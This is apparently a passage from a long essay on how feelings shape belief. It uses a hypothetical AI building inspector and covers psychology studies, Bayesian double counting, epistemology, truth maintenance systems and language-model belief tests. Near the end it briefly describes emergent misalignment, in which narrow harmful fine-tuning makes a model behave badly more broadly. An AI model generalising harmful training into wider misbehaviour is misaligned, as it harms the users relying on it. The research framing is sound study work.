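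By contrast, the experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* successfully put people in good or bad moods, but this changed their reports about their work, health and personality little or not at all. The questions were mostly worded neutrally, which may have reduced the effect of mood. In *Sadness-as-information*, Gangemi, Bongiovanni and colleagues (2026) found that sad participants set themselves lower standards and were about as satisfied with their performance as the others. The researchers had expected sad people to set higher standards because they would take their sadness as a sign that they were doing badly.

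These studies suggest that people sometimes use feelings as information, though less regularly than the weather study implied. Many of them measure satisfaction or liking, where a person's feelings are part of the right answer, so they are weaker evidence of how feelings affect factual beliefs, such as whether a building is safe.

Gangemi and colleagues review two older studies that are closer to the inspector's problem. Gasper and Clore (1998) found that people in a bad mood judged unpleasant events to be more likely. Arntz and colleagues (1995) found that patients with anxiety disorders inferred danger from their own anxious responses, while other people relied mainly on objective information.

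The likelihood ratio explains why this is a mistake for the patients in particular. Suppose a very anxious inspector feels afraid at 95% of unsafe buildings and 90% of safe ones, with or without cracks. The likelihood ratio for its fear is only 1.06, so feeling afraid should raise its credence that a building is unsafe only from 0.31 to 0.32. Those who feel afraid almost everywhere may rely on fear the most, even though it is the weakest evidence for them.

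### Somatic markers

For a feeling to give people information they couldn't otherwise state, it has to reflect something they don't yet know. The best-known example is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when people consider an option that has turned out badly before, their bodies react in a way that steers them away from it, sometimes before they are aware of the reaction.

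The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run. In a 1997 experiment, Damasio and his colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for these bad decks, and to avoid them before they could explain why. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who keep choosing badly in such games, did not sweat beforehand.

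The main criticism is that the players' bodies may have been reacting to what they already knew. Maia and McClelland repeated part of the experiment with more detailed questions and found that healthy players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured sweating. Those omissions limit what the new study can show about the body's role, but its findings still undermine the claim that healthy players' feelings came before their knowledge.

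Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that even if sweating precedes good choices, little evidence shows that it causes them. The bad decks also look better at first, so players must reverse an early preference. This kind of brain damage can make such reversals difficult, which could also explain why the patients failed.

*The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, by Colombetti, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. One holds that bodily states implement preferences in general, so that people need them to decide anything. The other holds that bodily states help people anticipate the long-term outcomes of their options. Only the second would make a feeling evidence about the world. Under the first, the feeling is part of the agent's utilities, and losing it would make choosing hard but leave the agent's beliefs intact. Jarrett (2017) describes patients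 who often seem paralysed by indecision, which fits the first version better.

The somatic marker research therefore describes how an agent's feelings could reflect patterns the agent hasn't identified, but it doesn't establish that people's feelings do this. An agent trained by past outcomes can react to a pattern before identifying it, and the reaction's reliability depends on how well those outcomes trained it.

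### Valence as sense data

Byrnes attributes selective search to valence's influence on attention, but he also counts valence among the body's internal senses, along with hunger and pain. In his account, the brain's world-model predicts valence and learns from it, as it does with sights and sounds. One commenter on his post doubted that the brain needs a separate input for valence, since people can observe their own thoughts after having them.

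If Byrnes is right, the brain uses valence to sort things into categories, just as it uses shape and colour. Someone may use the word "cult" for a close-knit ideological group they dislike. Byrnes sees no mistake in this unless they also insist that the word describes the group independently of how anyone feels about it.

Valence also produces the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences more specific judgments about it. If an admirer and a critic of Amazon both estimate the probability that the company is breaking antitrust law, the admirer will probably give the lower figure. Byrnes argues that this isn't always an error, because good qualities tend to go together, as do bad ones. Talented people are more likely than others to be conscientious, and a company that makes excellent exhaust silencers probably makes good tyres. Even the valence of an unknown word is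 slightly informative. If a speaker likes "fleeps" and dislikes "floops", a listener who knows neither word has a little evidence that a fleep is not a kind of floop.

Byrnes uses an example to explain the halo effect's accuracy. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and would later notice that people with one disliked trait often had another. The halo effect would be accurate because the correlation between shirts and murder had produced the dislike.

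The halo effect stops being useful once an agent knows the correlation behind it. In the example, someone who already knows how often people in purple shirts commit murder learns nothing more from disliking the shirt. The dislike comes from that same correlation, so its likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the fear caused only by the cracks. Valence summarises past experience, which is useful to an agent that has lost the details, as people usually have. A machine that still has those details on file doesn't need the summary.

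People can also use a summary to answer a more specific question. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that people who thought a technology had large benefits tended to think its risks were small. Reading a short text about the benefits also tended to change people's estimates of the risks. The researchers concluded that people consult a general feeling about the technology to answer both questions. Byrnes suspects that part of the result is a misunderstanding, because people asked how beneficial something is may instead say whether they think it is good overall. In that case, their beliefs about risk may be less distorted than their answers.

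### A model in which belief and feeling strengthen each other

The feelings discussed so far came from outside the belief, but beliefs also cause feelings. An agent that treats those feelings as evidence can grow more confident in a belief without any new evidence for it. Memon and Treur's 2010 agent model shows how this happens. In their example, a driver who has parked illegally sees a piece of paper on the windscreen and starts to believe it is a fine. The belief causes dread, and the dread strengthens the belief. From closer up, the paper looks more like an advertisement for a special offer, and pleasure strengthens that belief in the same way.

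The model draws on Damasio's theory of how the body produces feelings. A belief leads the agent to prepare a bodily response, the body changes, the brain senses the change, and the agent feels it. The feeling then strengthens the preparation, forming a loop. Memon and Treur add a second loop, from the feeling back to the belief. Damasio's hypothesis concerns options for action, but Memon and Treur extend it to beliefs because they find this plausible.

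The strengths of the stimulus (s), the belief (b) and the feeling (f) all run from 0 to 1. At each step of length Δt, the belief moves part of the way towards a target, g:

b(t + Δt) = b(t) + γ₁ × [g − b(t)] × Δt

g = β₁ × [1 − (1 − ω₁s)(1 − ω₂f)] + (1 − β₁) × ω₁s × ω₂f

The number γ₁ sets how quickly the belief changes. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ measure how strongly the stimulus and the feeling are connected to the belief. The target mixes two ways of combining the stimulus and the feeling. One lets them reinforce each other, so the result is at least as high as either, and the other multiplies them, so the result is no higher than either. The number β₁ sets the mixture and ranges from 0, for an agent as reluctant as possible to believe, to 1, for an agent as ready as possible. When β₁ is 0.5 and both weights are 1, the target is the average of s and f.

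The bodily preparation follows the same kind of equation, with the belief and the current feeling as inputs and its own settings, β₂ and γ₂. The feeling then takes on the strength of the preparation.

Suppose the stimulus is 0.3, both weights are 1, β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 1. With a β₂ of 1, the target for the feeling is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f), which is higher than f whenever the agent has any belief at all and the feeling is below 1. The feeling therefore keeps growing until it reaches 1. The belief settles at the average of the stimulus and the feeling:

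b = (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65

The table shows the process with steps of length 1 and both speeds set to 0.6, the value Memon and Treur use. For simplicity, the feeling is assumed to match the strength of the preparation immediately.

| Step | Stimulus | Belief | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

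The belief ends more than twice as strong, even though the stimulus never changes. A stimulus of 0.01 would eventually produce a belief of 0.505 in the same way.

Other settings give different results. The next table shows the strength at which the belief settles when both weights are 1, the stimulus is between 0 and 1, and the agent starts with some belief and some feeling, both below full strength. The figures in brackets are for a stimulus of 0.3.

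| | β₂ = 0 (weak emotional response) | β₂ = 0.5 | β₂ = 1 (strong emotional response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 0 (reluctant to believe) | 0 | 0 | s (0.30) |
| β₁ = 0.5 | s/2 (0.15) | s (0.30) | (1 + s)/2 (0.65) |
| β₁ = 1 (ready to believe) | s (0.30) | 1 | 1 |

In three of the nine cases, the belief ends up as strong as the stimulus, so the loop does no lasting harm. In four others, the belief ends up at 0 or 1 however strong the stimulus is, so the agent no longer responds to differences in its evidence.

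### Learning to trust a feeling

Memon and Treur also let the connection from feeling to belief grow with experience, as a model of how people acquire gut feelings. They use Hebbian learning, a principle from neuroscience in which a connection between neurons strengthens when both are active together:

ω₂(t + Δt) = ω₂(t) + [η × f × b × (1 − ω₂(t)) − ζ × ω₂(t)] × Δt

The learning rate η sets how fast the connection grows, and the extinction rate ζ sets how fast it fades. If the belief and the feeling hold steady, the connection settles at

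ω₂ = 1 / (1 + ζ / (η × b × f))

In one simulation, η is 0.02 and ζ is 0.0002, so the connection can reach 0.99 when belief and feeling are both at full strength, and 0.5 even when both are only 0.1. After learning, a stimulus of 0.6 produced a belief of 0.9.

The rule has no term for whether the belief was true. The driver's dread gains influence each time dread and the belief in a fine occur together, even if every piece of paper turns out to be an advertisement. Since the belief causes the dread, they will often occur together. Memon and Treur describe the result as judgment by experience, but the agent learns only from having the feeling, so it never learns how often the feeling was right.

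### Counting the same evidence twice

As a method of inference, the loop counts the same evidence more than once. The stimulus produces the belief, and the belief produces the feeling. Once the agent has taken the stimulus into account, the feeling is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the model, the feeling still strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief then produces a stronger feeling.

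An inspector could make the same mistake with Bayes' rule. Suppose its fear comes only from the cracks, but it treats the fear as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its credence rises from 0.31 to 0.57. The higher credence frightens it more, so it counts the fear again and reaches 0.80, then 0.92 after a third round. The inspector applies the rule correctly each time, but on the false assumption that the fear is new evidence.

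People do treat feelings as evidence. Gangemi and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's description of anxious patients who expect to feel anxious when they ask someone out and conclude from this that there must be something to fear. The thought causes anxiety, which then seems to confirm it. Depression may work differently. Two studies by Berle and Moulds found that depressed people relied on their feelings only slightly more than others did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

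Memon and Treur offer their model as a description of people and don't recommend it as a way to form accurate beliefs. They hope to build it into software that estimates how a person's beliefs respond to information and emotion. They validated the model only qualitatively, by showing that it can produce patterns like those in the psychological literature. They left fitting its settings to people's actual beliefs for future work.

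They also explain that such a test would be difficult because an experimenter would have to know what the news meant to each person as well as how each person tended to react. For example, two rivals for someone's affection might both hear that this person has chosen one of them. The news is good for one rival and bad for the other, and each may be biased towards believing good news or bad news, so both, either or neither may believe it. The model can also raise a belief, lower it or leave it unchanged, so matching the general pattern of someone's beliefs is weak evidence that it describes that person correctly.

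### What an inspector needs to know about its fear

An artificial inspector could avoid the loop if its designers made its fear depend on its sensors and not on its beliefs. It would also need to know which sensor readings had caused the fear. If the fear came from the cracks, the inspector should ignore it, because its calculation already includes them. If the fear came from the sound of shifting masonry, which the calculation had left out, it could be evidence. An engineer might do better to add the sound to the calculation, just as a count of past lies could replace anger. The fear is most useful when nobody can identify the pattern behind it, as may happen with a network that has learned from thousands of buildings.

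In that case, the inspector needs a record of how often its fear has been right. The record must cover buildings that its calculation would treat alike without the fear, because the overall rates of 60% and 20% are the same whether or not the fear adds information. Suppose engineers open up 100 cracked buildings and find that 31 are unsafe.

| Cracked buildings | Unsafe | Safe | Share of frightening buildings that are unsafe |
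|---|---|---|---|
| Fear independent of the cracks | Afraid at 19 of 31 | Afraid at 14 of 69 | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Fear caused only by the cracks | Afraid at 23 of 31 | Afraid at 51 of 69 | 23 of 74 (31%) |

The engineers also have to open up some buildings that left the inspector calm. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the frightening buildings are any worse than the rest. The record may not carry over to another city, where builders use different materials and harmless features may frighten the inspector.

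Finally, the inspector has to allow for fear left over from earlier events. Suppose that, after a near miss with a lorry, it feels afraid at half of the buildings that would normally leave it calm. Fear now arises at 80% of unsafe buildings and 60% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio for fear falls from 3 to 1.33. When the inspector feels afraid, its credence that a building is unsafe should therefore rise from 0.31 to 0.37 instead of 0.57.

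The near miss makes the fear weaker evidence, but not worthless. Students who could blame the room or the weather largely discounted their bad moods, but a person who knows about another cause for a feeling should usually discount it only in part. The size of the discount depends on how often the other cause produces the feeling by itself. People can seldom estimate this for their own moods, but a machine could measure it by logging its near misses and how frightened it was at each building afterwards.

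## Held beliefs and justified beliefs

Suppose two agents inspect the same building, and both are correctly convinced that it is sound. One tested the beams. The other wanted to finish inspecting the street before dark, walked through the hall and felt sure. They hold the same true belief with the same confidence, so a designer who compared only their beliefs would find no difference between them.

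Two agents may both believe that a building is sound, one because it tested the beams and the other because it hopes so. If the beams had been rotten, the first agent would have concluded that the building was unsafe, while the second would still have thought it sound. A colleague who knows this can rely on the first agent's verdict but learns nothing about the building from the second's. Philosophers say that both agents hold the belief but only the first agent's belief is justified. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief, though most require either adequate evidence or a reliable way of forming it.

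### Justified true belief

On a long-standing analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. The hopeful agent correctly believes that the building is sound but doesn't know it, because it was right only by luck.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper arguing that even a justified belief can be true by luck. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket as well. His conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

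Similarly, the beam-testing agent's instrument might have failed that morning and now read "sound" for every beam. If the building is sound, the agent's belief that it is sound will be true and, on many accounts, justified, but it won't be knowledge. So an agent can keep affect out of its beliefs and still lack knowledge. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to exclude such cases but haven't agreed on any.

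### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose the hopeful agent has the results of the beam tests in its memory but never consults them. The results give it an excellent reason to believe that the building is sound, but it believes this only because it hopes so. Most philosophers would say that its belief is still unjustified, because the agent has to base the belief on that reason. The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* quotes Goldman making this point about wishful thinking, which he thinks produces unjustified beliefs even when they fit the believer's evidence.

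On the simplest account of basing, an agent bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief. This suggests testing for basing by removing the reason and checking whether the agent still holds the belief. If the hopeful agent is just as convinced without the test results, it probably had not based its belief on them.

The deletion test can mislead, though. If the agent's hope and the test results are each enough to produce the belief, it will survive the removal of either one, even though it may rest on both. A reason can also cause a belief in the wrong way. Good test results might cheer the agent up, and its good mood might then make it think any building is sound. The results would have caused the belief, but only by improving the agent's mood, which sunny weather could also have done.

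Keith Lehrer challenged the causal account in 1971. He imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a terrible murder because he trusts tarot cards. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. The crime arouses such strong feelings that the argument would not convince him without the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows his client is innocent, because he understands why the argument works. Defenders of the causal account reply that he could have known this but doesn't. Their view is more useful to a designer, because a lawyer who depends on the cards will keep believing even if the argument turns out to contain a mistake.

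The basing requirement doesn't rule out every influence of affect. Kunda described people who search their memories for support for a conclusion they want. They may then base the conclusion on whatever they find, in which case their wish influences the search but not the inference they draw from it. Criticising them requires a standard for how people inquire, as well as for how they draw conclusions.

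### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), proposed a strict standard for both. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He worries that it may not be seaworthy and that he ought to pay for an expensive overhaul. He gets rid of the worry by dwelling on the ship's past voyages, trusting in Providence and dismissing his suspicions about the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

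Clifford considers the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. The owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his guilt depends on how he came by the belief. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

Someone might object that only the owner's action was wrong, and that he could have believed whatever he liked as long as he had the ship inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner should have had it inspected whatever he believed, but replies that nobody who wants to believe something can investigate it as fairly as a person in real doubt. The experiments on motivated memory partly support this claim. Clifford also thinks that each careless belief makes a person more credulous, and that credulous people encourage others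 to lie to them.

Clifford objects to the shipowner's comfort, which led him to a belief that the evidence didn't support, but not to his worry, which was a response to real signs of danger. If the shipowner had followed a rule to ignore all his feelings, he would have ignored the worry too. The worry didn't justify believing that the ship was unsound, but it was a good reason to have her examined.

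*What Does Emotion Teach Us About Self-Deception?* (Lauria and Preissmann, 2018) describes a driver who responds better than the shipowner. He notices that his brake pedal is less firm than usual, feels anxious and stops to check the car. Like the shipowner, he has evidence of a fault and wants there to be none. Philosophers disagree about why such a wish distorts one person's beliefs and not another's. Some think that self-deceivers must unconsciously intend to deceive themselves. Lauria and Preissmann argue that no intention is needed, because people's feelings filter information according to what matters to them. The difference between the driver and the shipowner may also be partly practical, since checking brakes takes a few minutes and overhauling a ship is expensive.

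Self-deception can also produce unwelcome beliefs. Lauria and Preissmann give the example of Othello, whose anxiety makes him believe that Desdemona is unfaithful although he desperately wants her to be faithful. Clifford's rule also covers this case. He condemns agitators whose prejudice and passion led them to accuse innocent people, and he would condemn them even if the accusations had turned out to be true.

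The usual objection to the rule is that nobody could follow it. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, describes an argument that following the rule strictly leads to endless demands for further evidence, eventually including evidence that people's senses are reliable. Zamulinski, in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, defends the milder position that it is a virtue to be disposed to try to follow the rule.

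Clifford allows people to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. An agent with credences can go further and report how strong its evidence is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), John Locke had already required people to proportion their confidence to their evidence. Graded confidence makes Clifford's rule much easier to follow but doesn't answer the question about the senses.

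### When James lets passion decide

The philosopher and psychologist William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), thought Clifford's rule too strict. By our "passional nature" he means influences such as hope, fear, prejudice and loyalty. He argues that it may decide what we believe, and indeed must, when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice meets three conditions:

- It is living, so both possibilities have some appeal for the person.
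- It is forced, so there is no way to avoid choosing.
- It is momentous, for example because the opportunity won't come again.

In such a case, leaving the question open is also a choice, and it carries its own risk of missing the truth.

James bases this on a conflict between two aims, believing what is true and avoiding error. People who believe nothing make no mistakes but miss every truth. Evidence cannot determine how much each aim should count, so James concludes that Clifford's caution itself expresses a feeling, the horror of being fooled. He is right that evidence alone cannot decide how sure we must be before we call something a belief. But that decision is like choosing a criterion for reporting cracks. Someone may reasonably require a credence of 0.9 or 0.99 before saying "I believe it", and neither requirement changes what their credence should be.

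The inspector must either close the building or leave it open, and the decision may be momentous. But only the action is forced, because the inspector can act on its credence without first forming a belief either way. The evidence also bears on the question, so James's thesis would not permit the inspector to believe what it hopes. James similarly recommends dispassion in most questions about nature because the facts don't depend on us.

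James has a better case for letting hope shape belief when the belief can help make itself true. He imagines a few robbers holding up a whole train of passengers. The robbers can count on one another, but each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else joins in, so nobody resists. Suppose resistance would succeed with a probability of 0.9 if all the passengers expected it to, and 0.1 if none did. A shared credence of either 0.9 or 0.1 would then make itself accurate, so evidence alone may not favour either. If hope leads the passengers to the higher one, it has not made them believe anything beyond the evidence. A single hopeful passenger still needs evidence about what the others expect. An inspector judging a beam also needs evidence, since confidence doesn't make the beam stronger.

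### Judging a feeling by its record

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) shifts attention from an agent's reasons to the processes that produce its beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory process reliabilism. The simplest form of the theory holds that a belief is justified if and only if it was formed by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception and memory usually qualify, but guesswork and wishful thinking do not.

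This theory allows affect to justify beliefs. If the inspector's fear reliably picks out dangerous buildings, a belief that comes from the fear can be justified even though the inspector can't explain it. But the share of true beliefs is a poor measure of what a feeling contributes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings are unsafe. A hopeful agent believes they are all safe. A fearful agent believes a building is unsafe whenever it feels afraid, which happens at 60% of unsafe buildings and 20% of safe ones.

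| | Hopeful agent: "It is safe" | Fearful agent: "It is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Times it forms the belief | 1,000 | 240 |
| Times the belief is true | 900 (90%) | 60 (25%) |
| Likelihood ratio of the feeling | 1 | 3 |

By the simple standard, hope is the more reliable process, but the hopeful agent is usually right only because most buildings are safe. It is equally hopeful about every building, so its hope carries no information about any particular one, whereas learning that an agent fears a building triples the odds that the building is unsafe.

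A reliabilist could answer that the fearful agent should adopt a credence of 0.25, matching how often such buildings are unsafe, instead of believing outright that the building is unsafe. The reliabilist could also judge hope by its record across many kinds of question, which would be poor. But this second answer faces what Rabinowitz (2006) calls the generality problem in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*. The hopeful agent's process could be described as wishful thinking, as wishful thinking about buildings, or as wishful thinking on streets where most buildings are sound. Each description gives a different success rate, and the theory doesn't specify which description to use. Goldman also considered a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but few people want to call the resulting beliefs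 justified.

Rabinowitz also discusses someone who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that they have it. Many philosophers deny that the beliefs this power gives them are justified. The inspector is in a similar position if its fear tracks danger but nobody has checked the fear's accuracy. On the simple theory, the inspector's belief is justified, while critics say the inspector also needs some reason to trust its fear. The dispute matters less once engineers have opened up enough buildings to measure the fear's likelihood ratio, because the inspector then has a reason that both sides accept.

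Goldman adds a condition that helps with incidental affect. A belief isn't justified if the agent could have used another reliable process that would have led it to give up the belief. An inspector would fail this condition if it had a log of its near misses on the road but never consulted it.

### When fear shapes the experience

So far, the agent's evidence has been separate from its feelings. The philosopher Susanna Siegel asks what happens if a feeling alters the evidence itself. In an example from *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Jill fears that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his face look angry to her, and she concludes that he is angry. She reasons as people normally do, by believing what she sees.

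Siegel argues that Jill's experience has lost at least some of its power to justify her belief. Otherwise, Jill could become more confident that Jack was angry because of an experience that her own fear had produced, even though Jack's actual mood had played no part in it. Siegel compares this to a bad inference. If Jill had reasoned directly from "I am afraid that he is angry" to "He is angry", everyone would call her conclusion unjustified, and it should make little difference that the same step took place in her vision.

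Philosophers such as Michael Huemer disagree with Siegel. On his view, if something seems true to a person and they have no reason to doubt it, they have at least some justification for believing it. Jill can't tell that fear has affected what she sees, and it would be odd to expect her to distrust her eyes. This is a good reason not to blame her, but a weaker reason to rely on her belief. A reliabilist who knew how she came to believe it would side with Siegel.

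The argument applies to people only if fear changes how things look to them, and research on wishful seeing gives reason to doubt that it does. Zhou's building inspector is a clearer example. Adding fear while the model described a building changed the description, and the stage that chose a posting then relied on the altered description. Whether or not the model's perception had changed, that later stage was in Jill's position, because nothing in the description showed that fear had influenced it. A designer could help by recording the model's emotional state alongside each description.

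### Knowledge and belief in logic

Designers who want to reason precisely about what agents believe often use epistemic logic, which grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In its notation, Kp means that the agent knows p, Bp means that it believes p, → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". An agent knows p if p is true in every situation consistent with its information. It believes p if p is true in every situation it considers plausible, and these need not include the actual one.

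| Axiom | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | The agent draws the consequences of what it knows or believes |
| T | Kp → p | none | What the agent knows is true |
| D | follows from T | ¬(Bp and B¬p) | The agent doesn't believe contradictory things |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | Bp → BBp | The agent is aware of what it knows or believes |
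| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | The agent is aware of what it doesn't know or believe |

The important difference between knowledge and belief is axiom T (Kp → p), which holds only for knowledge. An agent can believe that a building is safe when it isn't, but can't know it. Logicians usually add that knowledge implies belief (Kp → Bp). The linguistics paper *Strengthened, and weakened, by belief* uses that assumption to explain why "it is certain that" and "certainly" behave differently in English.

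The tester knows that the building is safe because its information rules out the situation in which the building is unsafe. The hopeful agent's information leaves open both the safe and the unsafe situation, so the agent doesn't know that the building is safe. It believes so because it takes only the pleasant situation seriously. This belief satisfies every axiom of KD45, which excludes inconsistency but allows wishful thinking.

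The two logics don't combine well for an agent that deceives itself. Suppose the building is unsafe, but the hopeful agent believes it knows the building is safe (BKp).

1. By axiom T, it doesn't know that the building is safe, because the building isn't safe (¬Kp).
2. By axiom 5 for knowledge, it knows that it doesn't know (K¬Kp).
3. Knowledge implies belief, so it believes that it doesn't know (B¬Kp).
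4. It now believes both that it knows and that it doesn't know, which axiom D forbids.

Under these assumptions, no agent can mistake a false belief for knowledge, though people often do. The usual fix is to drop axiom 5 for knowledge, since people who are wrong generally don't know that they don't know. A designer who models users with S5 will have trouble representing people whose wishes have misled them.

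Neither logic represents why an agent believes something. Sergei Artemov's justification logic does so by replacing "the agent knows p" with formulas meaning that a particular reason, t, supports p. Programmers had begun storing reasons some time earlier.

### A record of reasons

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each of an agent's beliefs and withdraws a belief when its reasons fail. A proposition is "in", meaning that the agent currently believes it, if at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. A reason can depend on some propositions being in and on others being out. Depending on a proposition being out lets an agent make assumptions, such as that a surveyor was qualified unless there is evidence to the contrary.

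Suppose a designer lets the inspector's wishes count as reasons. The inspector sees a green tag and concludes that the building is safe. An engineer then reports that the person who tagged it wasn't qualified.

| Proposition | Reason | Before the report | After the report | After deleting the wish as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door has a green tag | observation | in | in | in |
| The tagger was unqualified | engineer's report | out | in | in |
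| The tag is reliable | assumed unless the tagger was unqualified | in | out | out |
| The inspector wants the building to be safe | its goals | in | in | in |
| The building is safe | tag is there and reliable; or the inspector wants it to be safe | in | in | out |
| People can go back inside | the building is safe | in | in | out |

After the report, the inspector has lost its only evidence, but it keeps the belief because of the wish. The change is visible only in the stored reasons, where someone could see that the wish is now the only support and delete that support. Pimentel and Cravo's tagged wishes offer the same advantage. The inspector still believes, correctly, that it wants the building to be safe, but the wish no longer supports any other belief.

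Once the wish is deleted, the inspector has no opinion about whether the building is safe, and it ought to look at the building. It would need separate reasons to believe that the building is unsafe.

Doyle's system doesn't judge whether a reason is good. It accepted the wish because the designer had entered it as a reason. But it does reject circular support. If the inspector is afraid only because it believes the building is unsafe, and believes this only because it is afraid, the system accepts neither proposition. In Memon and Treur's model, by contrast, a strong emotional response can sustain a belief after the stimulus has disappeared. A designer could accidentally disable Doyle's safeguard by having the program record the inspector's fear as a fresh observation, because the circle would then no longer appear among the reasons.

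People seem to keep poorer records of their reasons for believing things. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores rated theirs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from such findings that people rarely remember their original reasons for a belief, and that trying to remember them would clutter their minds. A program has more room to store reasons, although checking them after every change still takes time.

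### Whether language models separate belief from fact

A language model on its own has no such list of beliefs and reasons, so researchers test the distinction by asking it questions. The largest test, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and put 13,000 questions to 24 models. It extended *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which covered 15 older models. In one type of question, a user states a belief, as in "I believe that...", and asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is always yes, even if the belief is false.

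Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024, verified true and false claims with about 91% accuracy. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, often because they corrected the user instead of answering. When the belief was someone else's, the drop was only 1.6%. The newer models could therefore represent a person as believing something false, and had trouble mainly when that person was the user.

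According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, just adding the word "really" to users' questions cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Most models also had a weak grasp of the principle that knowledge implies truth (axiom T).

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a likely explanation. They asked 10 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the same kind of question using 18 different expressions of belief. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". Models answered correctly about false claims 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, and 75.8% of the time when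 they didn't.

Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check the facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Requiring a fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could apparently distinguish the two questions but tended to answer the wrong one. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion, which is a more hopeful diagnosis than an inability to represent belief, though the models still got about one answer in five wrong when told not to check. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and the ones in the 2025 study are now at least a year old, so the best current systems may do better.

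*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character may not know that something has moved. Only 34% of the models were sensitive to what the character knew. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story used "John thinks" than when it described where John looked. A care robot that tracks what its user believes could also attribute a false belief because of wording, or make the opposite mistake of correcting a belief it was supposed to record.

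### What a model asserts and what it holds

These tests concern beliefs that models attribute to people. A model's own assertions raise a different problem, because a model playing Aristotle may assert that the Sun orbits the Earth as fluently as it denies this in other conversations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-play changes only what a model asserts or also what it treats as true.

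They used two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, and 15 personas, of which 10 were historical figures and five were typical people of some period. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

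Their first measure was a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Their second measure was behavioural. They presented a false claim as something the model had said, challenged it by saying that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would use it in its reasoning.

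Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of changing a model. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Open Character Training was a deeper intervention that used a written description of the character's outlook and had the model reflect on itself in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. The table gives the results for Llama.

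| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" on the probe | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
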